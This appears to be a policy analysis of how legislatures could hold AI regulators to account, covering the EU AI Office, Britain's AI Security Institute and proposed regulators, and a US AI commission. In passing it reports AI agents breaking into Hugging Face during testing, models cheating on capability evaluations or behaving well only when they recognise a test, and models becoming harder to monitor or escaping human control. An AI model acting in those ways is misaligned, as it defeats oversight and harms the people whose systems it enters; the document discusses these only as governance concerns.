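A process target is easy to write. The legislature could require the regulator to test 95 per cent of frontier models before release and publish the result each year. Outsiders could check the result by comparing a list of releases with a list of test reports.

Someone would first have to define a frontier model, since a narrow definition makes the share easier to raise. The World Internet Conference notes that AISI's trends report drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. MPs can see from that number how busy AISI has been, but they cannot calculate its coverage without a count of the models it should have tested.

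A quick test would also count toward the target as much as a thorough one. In its main cyber tests, AISI let each model process up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In its simulated attacks on whole networks, it allowed up to 100 million and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A regulator short of money could run only the cheaper test and still report that it had examined the model.

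The model can also change after the test. AISI reported on Mythos Preview and then received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A target based on testing before release misses models that companies use internally. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so the regulator could have scored 100 per cent on such a target in the month of the break-in.

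*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that specific rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles and close oversight, then adding more detailed rules over time. Broad principles would make the regulator harder to judge, so a simple figure for coverage is still worth publishing. It would show whether the regulator had stopped testing, though not whether its tests were any good. As with the drug regulator's deadlines, the figure would probably become less informative once officials' careers depended on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

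### Whether a rough standard would do

The measurements from 2026 suggest that an imprecise target would work for AI capability but not for risk. A legislature could set such a target by asking an AI regulator to keep the risk "low", or to act whenever a model passed a rough line. Supporters could argue that the nuclear safety goals are uncertain too, yet the nuclear regulator's staff still use them.

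Suppose the law had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than eight hours. All three of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above that line, so METR's difficulty with cheating would not have mattered much, although the lowest confidence interval reached down to five hours. Estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing also disagree, but all the recent ones put the doubling time at eight months or less. By any of these estimates, a regulator that tested models only once a year would have been too slow. Legislators can use a poor measurement if they set the line low enough that the likely errors don't change the answer, though some harmless models will then face extra checks.

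A rough limit on risk makes it harder to hold a regulator to account than a numerical target does. When inflation is 3.8 per cent, the Governor of the Bank of England can give reasons, but he cannot claim to have met the 2 per cent target. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI run from about 0.1 to 20 per cent, so a regulator could defend calling it "low" or "high" and choose whichever suited it. Koessler and colleagues note that limits in words alone, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", seem to be very uncommon in regulation.

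Legislators can fairly hold the regulator responsible for whether safeguards keep up as models become more capable, but not for the increase in capability itself. They could ask how many models had crossed the capability threshold, and how many of those had safeguards that withstood 100 hours of attack by outside experts. This would be a resilience standard like the one for British pension funds. Other experts could repeat the attack, the regulator could demand better safeguards, and testing each new model would produce a result within months.

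Developers could game the figure by training their models against familiar attacks, so testers would need to keep their methods secret and change them often. It would also miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, and models that behaved well only because they recognised the test. Even so, it comes closer to meeting the four requirements than any of the five candidates in the table.

### Scoring institutions instead of risk

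Another approach is to judge whether a country has the right institutions rather than try to measure the danger. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference published an index that does this for 24 countries, including Britain, China and the United States. Its researchers used public documents to assess 22 indicators, each built from several more detailed ones, and placed each country in a tier. The top two tiers mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

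| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Controlling risky deployments | 5 of 24 |

Scores on an index like this can change within a year, and a legislature can see what is missing. But governments can raise their scores most easily by publishing documents. The detailed indicators include having a national AI strategy, a plan for standards and a body that coordinates departments. A country could have all of these and still allow the release of a dangerous model. Because the index assesses whole countries, it cannot distinguish a weak regulator from a weak law. Contributors to the study included staff from companies that such regulators would oversee, such as Alibaba,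 Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

A few of the detailed indicators are more demanding. They measure whether officials have actually suspended or restricted a system, dealt with a specific incident, or adopted an auditor's recommendations. A parliamentary committee could ask an AI regulator the same questions every year. The regulator would have to answer with cases, which outsiders could investigate.

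## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can investigate and fine the developers of frontier AI. It enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act of 2024 that cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks its powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But the law sets no target for what the Office should achieve, and most of the bodies that check its work cannot make it act.

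### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, not a separate agency. The amended AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the Office as "the Commission's function" of supervising AI and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the Office, but it remains free to organise its own departments.

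The Commission picks the Office's head and staff. EU civil servants are hard to dismiss, but their superiors can move them to other posts. The Office's money comes from the EU budget, which the European Parliament and national governments negotiate every year. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which promises the Office "adequate resources" but specifies no amount and does not change the budget procedure. Tucker's test of independence requires job security and a budget free of annual votes, and the Office has neither in the sense he meant.

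The AI Office also works for politicians who want other things from AI companies. The Commission promotes European AI firms and is seeking a global agreement on AI that would need American support. The Office itself does some of the promotion. When it briefed an advisory forum of companies and campaigners in November 2026, it reported on its "innovation work" as well as enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Commissioners could want the Office to be lenient with American developers to avoid a dispute with Washington, or strict with them to help European rivals.

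Article 70 of the Act requires the national authorities that enforce its other rules, such as those on recruitment software, to be independent. The Act does not require this of the Office, which supervises frontier models. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the Office some protection from national ministers but none from the commissioners themselves.

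### What the Office can do to a developer

The Office has had four main powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| Power | Article | What the developer faces |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Handing over documents, such as technical records and summaries of training data |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Tests by the Office or by experts it appoints, with access that can include source code |
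| Require measures | 93 | An order to fix a breach or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Office would normally start with questions and evaluate a model only if the answers were not enough. A developer can offer commitments to reduce a serious risk. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

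Before any of this, the Office talks to companies informally. The European Commission says these "technical compliance dialogues" will continue and that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Talking may well fix problems faster than a legal case, but outsiders cannot see what the Office asked for or what it let pass. The bank supervisors Wills describes also rely on private pressure.

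The Omnibus extended the Office's supervision to most AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) whose maker also developed the underlying model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms. In these cases, its officials can enter a company's premises, seal its records and impose daily penalties. Member states were wary of this during the negotiations, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported on a draft that would have restricted the Office further.

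The Act does not apply to the testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, which could be a major gap. OpenAI might argue that part of the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test, was outside the Office's authority. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled on how broad that exemption is.

### Companies write their own risk criteria

Article 1 of the AI Act lists four aims: a better internal market, more use of trustworthy AI, a "high level of protection" for health, safety and rights, and support for innovation. Nobody has ranked or quantified these aims. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it doesn't state how much risk is too much. The Office therefore chooses part of its own goal, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does.

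Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels. The methodology is meant to help the Commission decide which uses of AI to ban, class as high-risk or place under labelling rules, and it doesn't cover how dangerous a frontier model may be.

A voluntary code of practice spells out in detail how the rules apply to frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not. Under the code, developers state their own criteria for acceptable risk, which outsiders struggle to verify because nobody can measure the risk reliably. The Office therefore starts from a company's own standard when it assesses whether that company has kept risk to an acceptable level.

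The Office doesn't have to accept that standard. The Omnibus notes that following a code creates no legal presumption that a company has obeyed the Act, so officials could tell a developer that its criteria are too lax. The Commission must also publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. But if the Office accepted lax criteria, a member of the European Parliament would have no official figure to show that it was wrong. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other companies to expect more questions. That rewards a company for signing, whatever level of risk it then declares acceptable.

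### The scientific panel, and an alert that goes nowhere

Article 68 provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the Office. The Commission chose 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, most members work in universities, no more than three come from any one country, and all have declared their interests. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents.

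Panel members like these do not depend on the Commission for a living, though one who wants a second term has a small reason not to annoy it. The panel is also not entirely separate from the Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate of Oxford University is the Lead Scientific Adviser for the Office's enforcement work, and he is also on the panel.

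The panel's main power is to issue a qualified alert. Under Article 90, it may do so if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model belongs in the Act's most closely supervised class. For example, the panel could issue an alert if its experts came to believe that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. An implementing regulation sets out the procedure.

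1. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for an alert, since Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the threshold as a simple majority of members. They send it on 1 March, with the facts and their reasons.
2. The Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. On 10 March it asks for more evidence, and the alert no longer counts as complete.
3. The panel supplies the evidence on 24 March, so the Office now has until 7 April.
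4. On 7 April the Office decides to take no measures. It must then close the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).

So the Office cannot simply ignore the alert. The panel will probably see when the case is closed, because the secure system for sending alerts has a function for closing them. Article 90 obliges the Office to inform the AI Board, where member states sit, before it acts on an alert and to report any measures it takes. It does not require the Office to tell the Board, Parliament or the public when it decides to do nothing. Nor does it require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although the panel must give reasons for sending one.

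Article 90 says that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The preamble to the Act is worded more firmly. It says that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* shows, but a preamble only helps courts to interpret a law. The experts could still ask the Commission to send the developer a request for information. They could also complain in public, although each has signed a declaration of confidentiality that may limit what they can reveal.

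The EU already has a better rule for a less dangerous problem. Since July 2026, a national authority that suspects a breach involving an AI system the Office oversees can ask the Office to step in. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to act or give its reasons for not acting. This act-or-explain rule is similar to the one for answering American air accident investigators, except that the American deadline is 90 days. If the Office opens a formal investigation into such a system, it must also publish its decision, even if it closes the case without finding a breach.

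A Dutch official worried about a developer's chatbot is entitled to an answer, but Article 90 gives no such right to 31 scientists on the scientific panel who think the model inside that chatbot could cause a disaster. Legislators could fix this with a short amendment. The Office might fairly object that publishing an alert could help criminals or damage a company that had done nothing wrong, but it could give its reasons to the panel and a parliamentary committee in confidence, and publish them once the danger had passed.

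Outsiders have few other ways to prompt action on a model. Members of the public can use the Commission's new complaints tool to report an AI system, but not a breach of the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, and people who work with a developer can report it anonymously.

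### What the other checks can compel

The AI Board has a representative from each member state. The Office must consult it before evaluating a model, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing the code of practice. But the Board cannot order an investigation or stop one. It also meets rarely. Its tenth meeting was on 18 November 2026 and it expects to hold the next in early March, so the Office could receive an alert from the panel and close it between meetings.

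The European Parliament can veto changes to some of the rules. If the Commission wants to change the thresholds that determine which models get the closest supervision, either Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block the change within three months. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to make such changes. Parliament has less power over enforcement. Its members can question commissioners, argue about the budget, and remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though they would not use that vote over one neglected alert.

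The Court of Justice is the strongest check on the Office. It can cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines, under Article 101 for models and under the Omnibus for AI systems. This protects companies from excessive enforcement but does much less to correct weak enforcement, since a developer that has escaped a fine has no reason to sue.

The European Ombudsman looks into complaints of maladministration, and the European Court of Auditors examines how EU bodies spend their money. Both can embarrass the Commission with a critical report, but neither can make the AI Office investigate a model or fine a developer.

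Of these bodies, only the Court can overturn a decision to fine a company, and none can readily overturn a decision not to act against one. A regulator in that position may gradually become more lenient.

### The first four months

The Office used its new powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

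Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, says the documents were titled "Simple request for information". This title could mislead, because a company need not answer a "simple request" about an AI system. Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, and Christoph writes that developers who fail to respond face fines.

The summer's security incidents then gave the Office something specific to ask about. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' own results. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to a news report that Uuk summarises. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected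 and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December, the Office was not publicly known to have gone further. In an open letter backed by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, three campaign groups urged EU leaders to follow through on the requests. The groups called for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to check claims about computing power and test results.

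Four months is too short a time to call the Office weak. The Commission started cases against large platforms within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but Christoph notes that those cases produced no fines in the first year. Orders may also matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that a bigger risk for companies would be having to stop using a system until they could prove that it complied. Still, after four months it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a regulator is patient or timid, and the law gives them no measure for judging this.

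A staff shortage would also slow the Office down. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced" for its task and describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. Pour Demain, a think tank that also signed the open letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is a reasonable number, since the US Federal Reserve once had about as many people supervising eight banking groups. The Omnibus lets the Office recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, which may help a little. Fines under the same provisions go to the general EU budget, so the Office does not profit from imposing them.

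### Marking its own work, and the case for an agency

By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how the Office is working, whether it has enough power and whether it needs more resources. Since the Office is legally part of the Commission, the Commission will be assessing itself. It must take account of the views of Parliament, the Council and the Board, but Article 112 does not require an outside reviewer. The Commission could still choose to bring one in, as the Bank of England did with Ben Bernanke.

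The evaluation will also come late. The Commission has two years to produce it, while models' cyber abilities have been doubling within months.

A second report, due by August 2029 and every four years after that, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act. The Commission must publish this report, whereas Article 112 requires it only to send the 2028 evaluation to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must consider the need for an agency again in 2031. The original Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, so an agency recommended in 2029 might not open until the early 2030s.

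A separate agency could have a head with a fixed term, whom commissioners could not reassign for being difficult. It could leave the promotion of European AI to others, much as the US Congress separated accident investigators from the department that ran the aviation regulator. The Commission would also no longer be both the regulator and the body that reviews it.

But a new agency would spend its first years hiring from a very small pool of experts, some of whom already work for the Office. It would separate the supervision of AI from the supervision of online platforms, just after the Omnibus brought the two closer together. Its budget would probably still depend on annual negotiations. The governments that wanted to restrict the Office in 2026 would also have a say in the agency's powers, so it could end up more independent than the Office but less able to act.

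The case for an agency would be much stronger if commissioners were found to have swayed the Office's decisions for the sake of trade or industry. Outsiders would now have trouble finding this out. Requiring the Office to explain why it closes an alert would take far less time than setting up an agency, and the explanations would be some of the best evidence on whether the EU needs one.

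## The UK AI Security Institute and the proposals for a statutory regulator

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but it has none of the EU AI Office's powers. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a developer or stop a release, and companies work with it voluntarily. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. By December 2026 it had not introduced them, and two parliamentary committees had, within ten weeks of each other, called for a new regulator.

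### A unit of a government department

The government set up AISI in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), since replaced by a larger Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers can change or close it by announcement. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech.

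The department appoints AISI's director, a civil servant, without a parliamentary hearing. Employment law gives the director some protection against dismissal but little against a move to another post. Some staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They understand the models well but may share the outlook of the companies they test.

AISI's money comes from its department. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) put AISI's allocation at £400 million up to the end of the decade, which would be roughly £60 million a year. Existing regulators had received £10 million between them to build up their AI skills. The paper also urged AISI to be more open about how much money it receives and how it spends it.

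AISI publishes research, test results and reports on trends in what models can do. MPs can question its staff, and did so on 13 October 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing that began with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, moved on to four AI companies and ended with AISI and senior government officials. But under Cabinet Office guidance, civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers, so an AISI official could not easily tell MPs that the government had ignored a warning. By contrast, the Governor of the Bank of England answers to MPs for his own decisions.

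Ministers also influence which of AISI's warnings the public sees. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of Commons committee chairs. He had received a letter from AISI about the growing risks and asked AISI to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it. Another prime minister might have kept the letter private. No law requires ministers or developers to answer AISI's warnings, whereas the US Secretary of Transportation must answer the air accident investigators within 90 days.

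### Whether companies would still cooperate

The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI itself to become the regulator, because the safety promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 are still voluntary. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences:

- a training licence for developers of models that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training;
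- a compute licence for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10¹⁷ of these operations a second;
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not make it significantly more capable.

The compute licence would cover many fairly small facilities. Roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed would reach 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre running at exactly that rate would need about three years to train a model at the first threshold. The regulator could spend much of its time on organisations with no prospect of building a frontier model.

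An AI Security Board would set the thresholds, which would give it some goal independence, and could order a company to shut down a model. ControlAI calls this regulator independent but places it under DSIT, and does not say who would appoint the board or when ministers could dismiss its members.

The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, wants a statute that would make AISI independent of ministers but give it no regulatory powers, since companies might stop trusting a body that could punish them. AISI still has no such statute. The think tank's model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data and is legally independent of the health department, while a separate regulator enforces the law. The think tank also argues that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became less effective because an earlier government meant to make it independent but never did.

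The Tony Blair Institute accepted that Britain might eventually need a separate regulator for frontier AI, but others want one now. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development that would work from broad principles. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie addresses the worry that companies would tell AISI less if the regulator could use the information against them. He proposes keeping the two bodies separate and strictly limiting what AISI can pass on. He points out that Britain dealt with a similar problem in financial services decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to share their secrets with the competition and communications regulators.

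Ritchie is equally worried that voluntary cooperation will fail even without a regulator. At present companies get free expert testing, and AISI's results can be good publicity because they show how capable a model is as well as how dangerous. Cooperation becomes less attractive to a company as its models become more dangerous. Some companies might prefer not to be told about a new risk, because if they released the model anyway, a victim might later use AISI's warning to argue that they were negligent.

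A strict barrier between AISI and the regulator would also keep the regulator from learning about dangers that AISI finds. Suppose AISI finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and the developer does nothing. The regulator would have the power to act but would not know about the danger. The Tony Blair Institute wants AISI to be able to share relevant findings with regulators. A reasonable compromise would keep routine findings confidential but require AISI to report an immediate and serious danger. Parliament could also stop claimants from using AISI's reports in lawsuits for damages, as American law does for air accident reports.

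Nobody knows how companies would respond to a statutory regulator, because Britain has not tried one. But the fear of losing their cooperation is a stronger argument against turning AISI into the regulator than against creating a separate one. If the law gave a separate regulator its own right to test models, a company that refused AISI's voluntary tests would still face compulsory ones. The regulator would need its own testers, though, and would have to compete with AISI and the companies to hire them.

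Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the regulator's main sanction would be to keep a model off the British market. Critics say this would deprive Britain of useful models without protecting it, since a virus made with an American model could still spread to Britain. Ritchie accepts part of this but notes that Britain can block a model for less extreme reasons, such as a tendency to start sexual conversations with children. He also argues that having no regulator leaves decisions to others. When the US government stopped non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model, Britain had no say and no equivalent power.

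### A regulator for all of AI

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that British law puts too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI and too little on those that design it. Regulators also have no power to test a system before release or keep a dangerous one off the market. The committee, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, began its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings.

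The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a single, independent statutory regulator. The regulator would monitor harms, take complaints, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) explains that the regulator could also test new systems before release and withdraw risky ones. Developers would need approval before offering systems that posed a high risk to human rights. The committee also proposed prohibiting systems, such as artificial superintelligence, that risk very serious harm and could escape human control (quoted in Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, 2026).

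A statute would protect such a regulator from the kind of reorganisation that ministers can impose on AISI. Its freedom to refuse a minister's wishes would also depend on who appointed its board, how long members served and who set its budget.

Its breadth could make it hard to judge. The same body would deal with an employer whose software wrongly flags workers for discipline and with a model that might escape human control. It could resolve thousands of complaints every year while overseeing dangerous models badly, and MPs might not notice. Ludlam and colleagues raise a related objection, that one central body could lack specialist knowledge of fields as different as healthcare and law. At least 13 regulators already have some responsibility for AI. When they gave evidence in February 2026, they asked for more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources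 greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

The government had two months, until 14 November, to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the government missed the deadline. It replied later that month. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, and would keep the present framework under review.

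In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government had said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The committee could make ministers say where they stood on that promise, but it could not make them keep it or set a date for deciding. "Under review" also contains no commitment that MPs can check next year. A backbencher's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, has since reached Parliament. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes it as the latest in a series of such bills, which seldom become law without the government's support.

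### Leaving the acceptable risk to ministers

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concentrates on the safety and security of frontier AI. The MPs praised AISI but noted that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of an incident, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

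The House of Commons select committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, beginning with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. Companies told the committee they would not release unsafe models. But Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* notes that each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold.

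The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause risky training, block a release and suspend a service. These powers would apply while a company was still developing a model, a stage that the EU's AI Act exempts.

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would give them the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce their decision. The regulator would therefore have operational independence without goal independence, like the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee.

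For example, ministers might rule that a company may release a model able to help amateurs make a dangerous virus only if its safeguards survive 100 hours of attack by experts. If criminals later used an approved model to make such a virus, MPs could ask whether ministers had set too low a standard, AISI had misjudged the model's abilities or the regulator had run the test badly. At present each could blame the others, and the company could fairly say that nobody had told it what standard to meet.

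Ministers are the weak point, because a government that wanted a new data centre could relax the limit just before the company investing in it released a model. Parliament could guard against this by adapting the Climate Change Act's procedure for changing the 2050 target, with AISI giving the expert advice and both Houses voting on any new limit.

The government's reply is due by 18 January 2027. Burnham's announcements of 30 November suggest that he is putting more effort into an international agreement. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under one of its principles, independent experts would check whether developers were managing the risks. In November, his government declined to commit to putting Britain's own experts on a statutory footing.

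### Nineteen regulators and a yearly report

Ministers have already asked existing regulators to account for their work on AI. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), from the science and business departments (DSIT and DBT), lists 19 regulators that received a letter in January 2026. Each had to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on its progress every year. The list includes the Civil Aviation Authority and Ofsted, which inspects schools, but not Ofcom, which enforces online safety law.

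On 1 April, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, answered two requests on behalf of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The first was for a plan to enable *safe* innovation. The second, which did not use the word "safe", was for a yearly report on how the PRA's approach had "enabled innovation and growth driven by AI in the financial sector".

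Most of their letter is a list of activities, and it contains no target.

| What the Bank described | What it can tell MPs | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of financial firms every two years | How widely firms use AI | Whether AI has made any bank less safe |
| Roundtables with banks and insurers | Whether firms find the rules a burden | Whether the rules protect customers |
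| A consortium studying dependence on outside AI providers and contagion between markets | Which dangers the Bank is examining | How many banks could cope if a provider failed |
| AI tools for its own supervisors | How the Bank is using AI | Whether they help it catch problems sooner |

At the roundtables, most firms saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though regulated companies have an obvious reason to think so. Breeden and Woods propose to put the yearly report in the PRA's existing Business Plan and Annual Report.

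The letter is a fair answer to what ministers asked, and the Bank is clearly studying the risks. But nothing in it would let an outsider conclude that the PRA had failed. The open letter on inflation starts from a published figure that the Governor cannot choose, whereas in this letter the regulator picks its own evidence and can always find another meeting or discussion paper to report. If the PRA had good reason to hold up a bank's use of AI, the report would show the delay but not the reason for it.

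Ministers could improve the report by asking how many important banking services depend on a single AI provider, and how many of those could keep running for a week without it. The American restrictions on Fable showed that a foreign government can suddenly cut off access to a model. Ministers could also ask how many serious AI incidents banks had, and how many of those the PRA learned of from the banks. These figures would be imperfect, but MPs could compare them from one year to the next.

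### Who has time to read the answers

Even a good report does little to hold a regulator to account unless somebody examines it. In February 2024 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee published *Who watches the watchdogs?*, on the performance and independence of British regulators. The committee found that Parliament's scrutiny of them was patchy. Select committees have small staffs and scrutinise whole government departments as well as their regulators, so they tend to look closely at a regulator only after something has gone wrong.

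The peers proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance, which would examine regulators and advise Parliament, much as the National Audit Office does for public spending. The then Conservative government rejected the idea. The January 2026 letters produce more reporting, but ministers chose the questions and asked mainly about innovation.

A committee of MPs would find an AI regulator particularly difficult to scrutinise because the MPs would have to judge whether officials had run the right tests on a model, and few parliamentary staff could do that. AISI's researchers could, but they work for ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's plan to make AISI independent would therefore be more useful if Parliament also created a separate regulator. AISI could then review a sample of the regulator's decisions each year and report directly to MPs. It could not credibly do this if it were the regulator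 itself, as ControlAI proposes.

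## A US federal AI agency and the President's power to remove its heads

British ministers can reorganise AISI because no statute protects it. Congress could create an American AI regulator by statute, but since June 2026 the President could probably dismiss its heads at will. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, nevertheless argues in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) that the country needs such a regulator now because of current risks and growing public concern.

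Sunstein's proposal is a list of 16 short notes, which he calls preliminary and tentative. The commission could investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, write rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should license AI or charge the companies for its costs.

### Sunstein's design choices

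Sunstein would give the commission five members, one of them the chair. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has this structure, while a single administrator runs the Environmental Protection Agency. He prefers five members because a group deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. A commissioner who loses a vote can also publish a dissent, so outsiders can see that the decision was contested. A single head could act faster and would be clearly responsible for the agency's decisions.

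Sunstein also sees a good argument for making the commission independent of the President, to reduce political pressure, though he acknowledges counterarguments. He doubts that the Constitution still allows such independence.

In some cases the commission might have to consult the Secretaries of Defense and State and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The two secretaries would know things about foreign governments and weapons that the commissioners might not. But consultation would also give the administration an early chance to object. Unless the commission had to publish a summary of the advice, outsiders could not tell whether officials had persuaded it or pressured it.

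The commission might also have to report on AI's risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. Anyone could check whether the commission met that deadline, as they can with the drug regulator's, but meeting it would not show that the report was good. The Senate can take months to confirm nominees, so the 90 days could run out before the commissioners had started work. Congress could start the 90 days when a majority of them took office, and require the commission to state its goals in the report. Sunstein's notes set no target and suggest only that the commission should generally weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules.

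### How the law used to protect commissioners

For most of the twentieth century, Congress relied on three protections. Commissioners served fixed terms that ended in different years, so a new President could not immediately replace them all. No more than a bare majority could belong to one party. The President could remove a commissioner only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

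The Supreme Court approved the last of these in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his policies. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so Congress could stop a President from dismissing commissioners merely because he disagreed with them.

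President Trump stopped observing this protection in 2025. In early May he dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose term ran to the end of 2026. Brown received no explanation and immediately lost access to his office and staff, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group representing him. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration asked a judge to dismiss Brown's lawsuit and said that Trump had acted within his rights.

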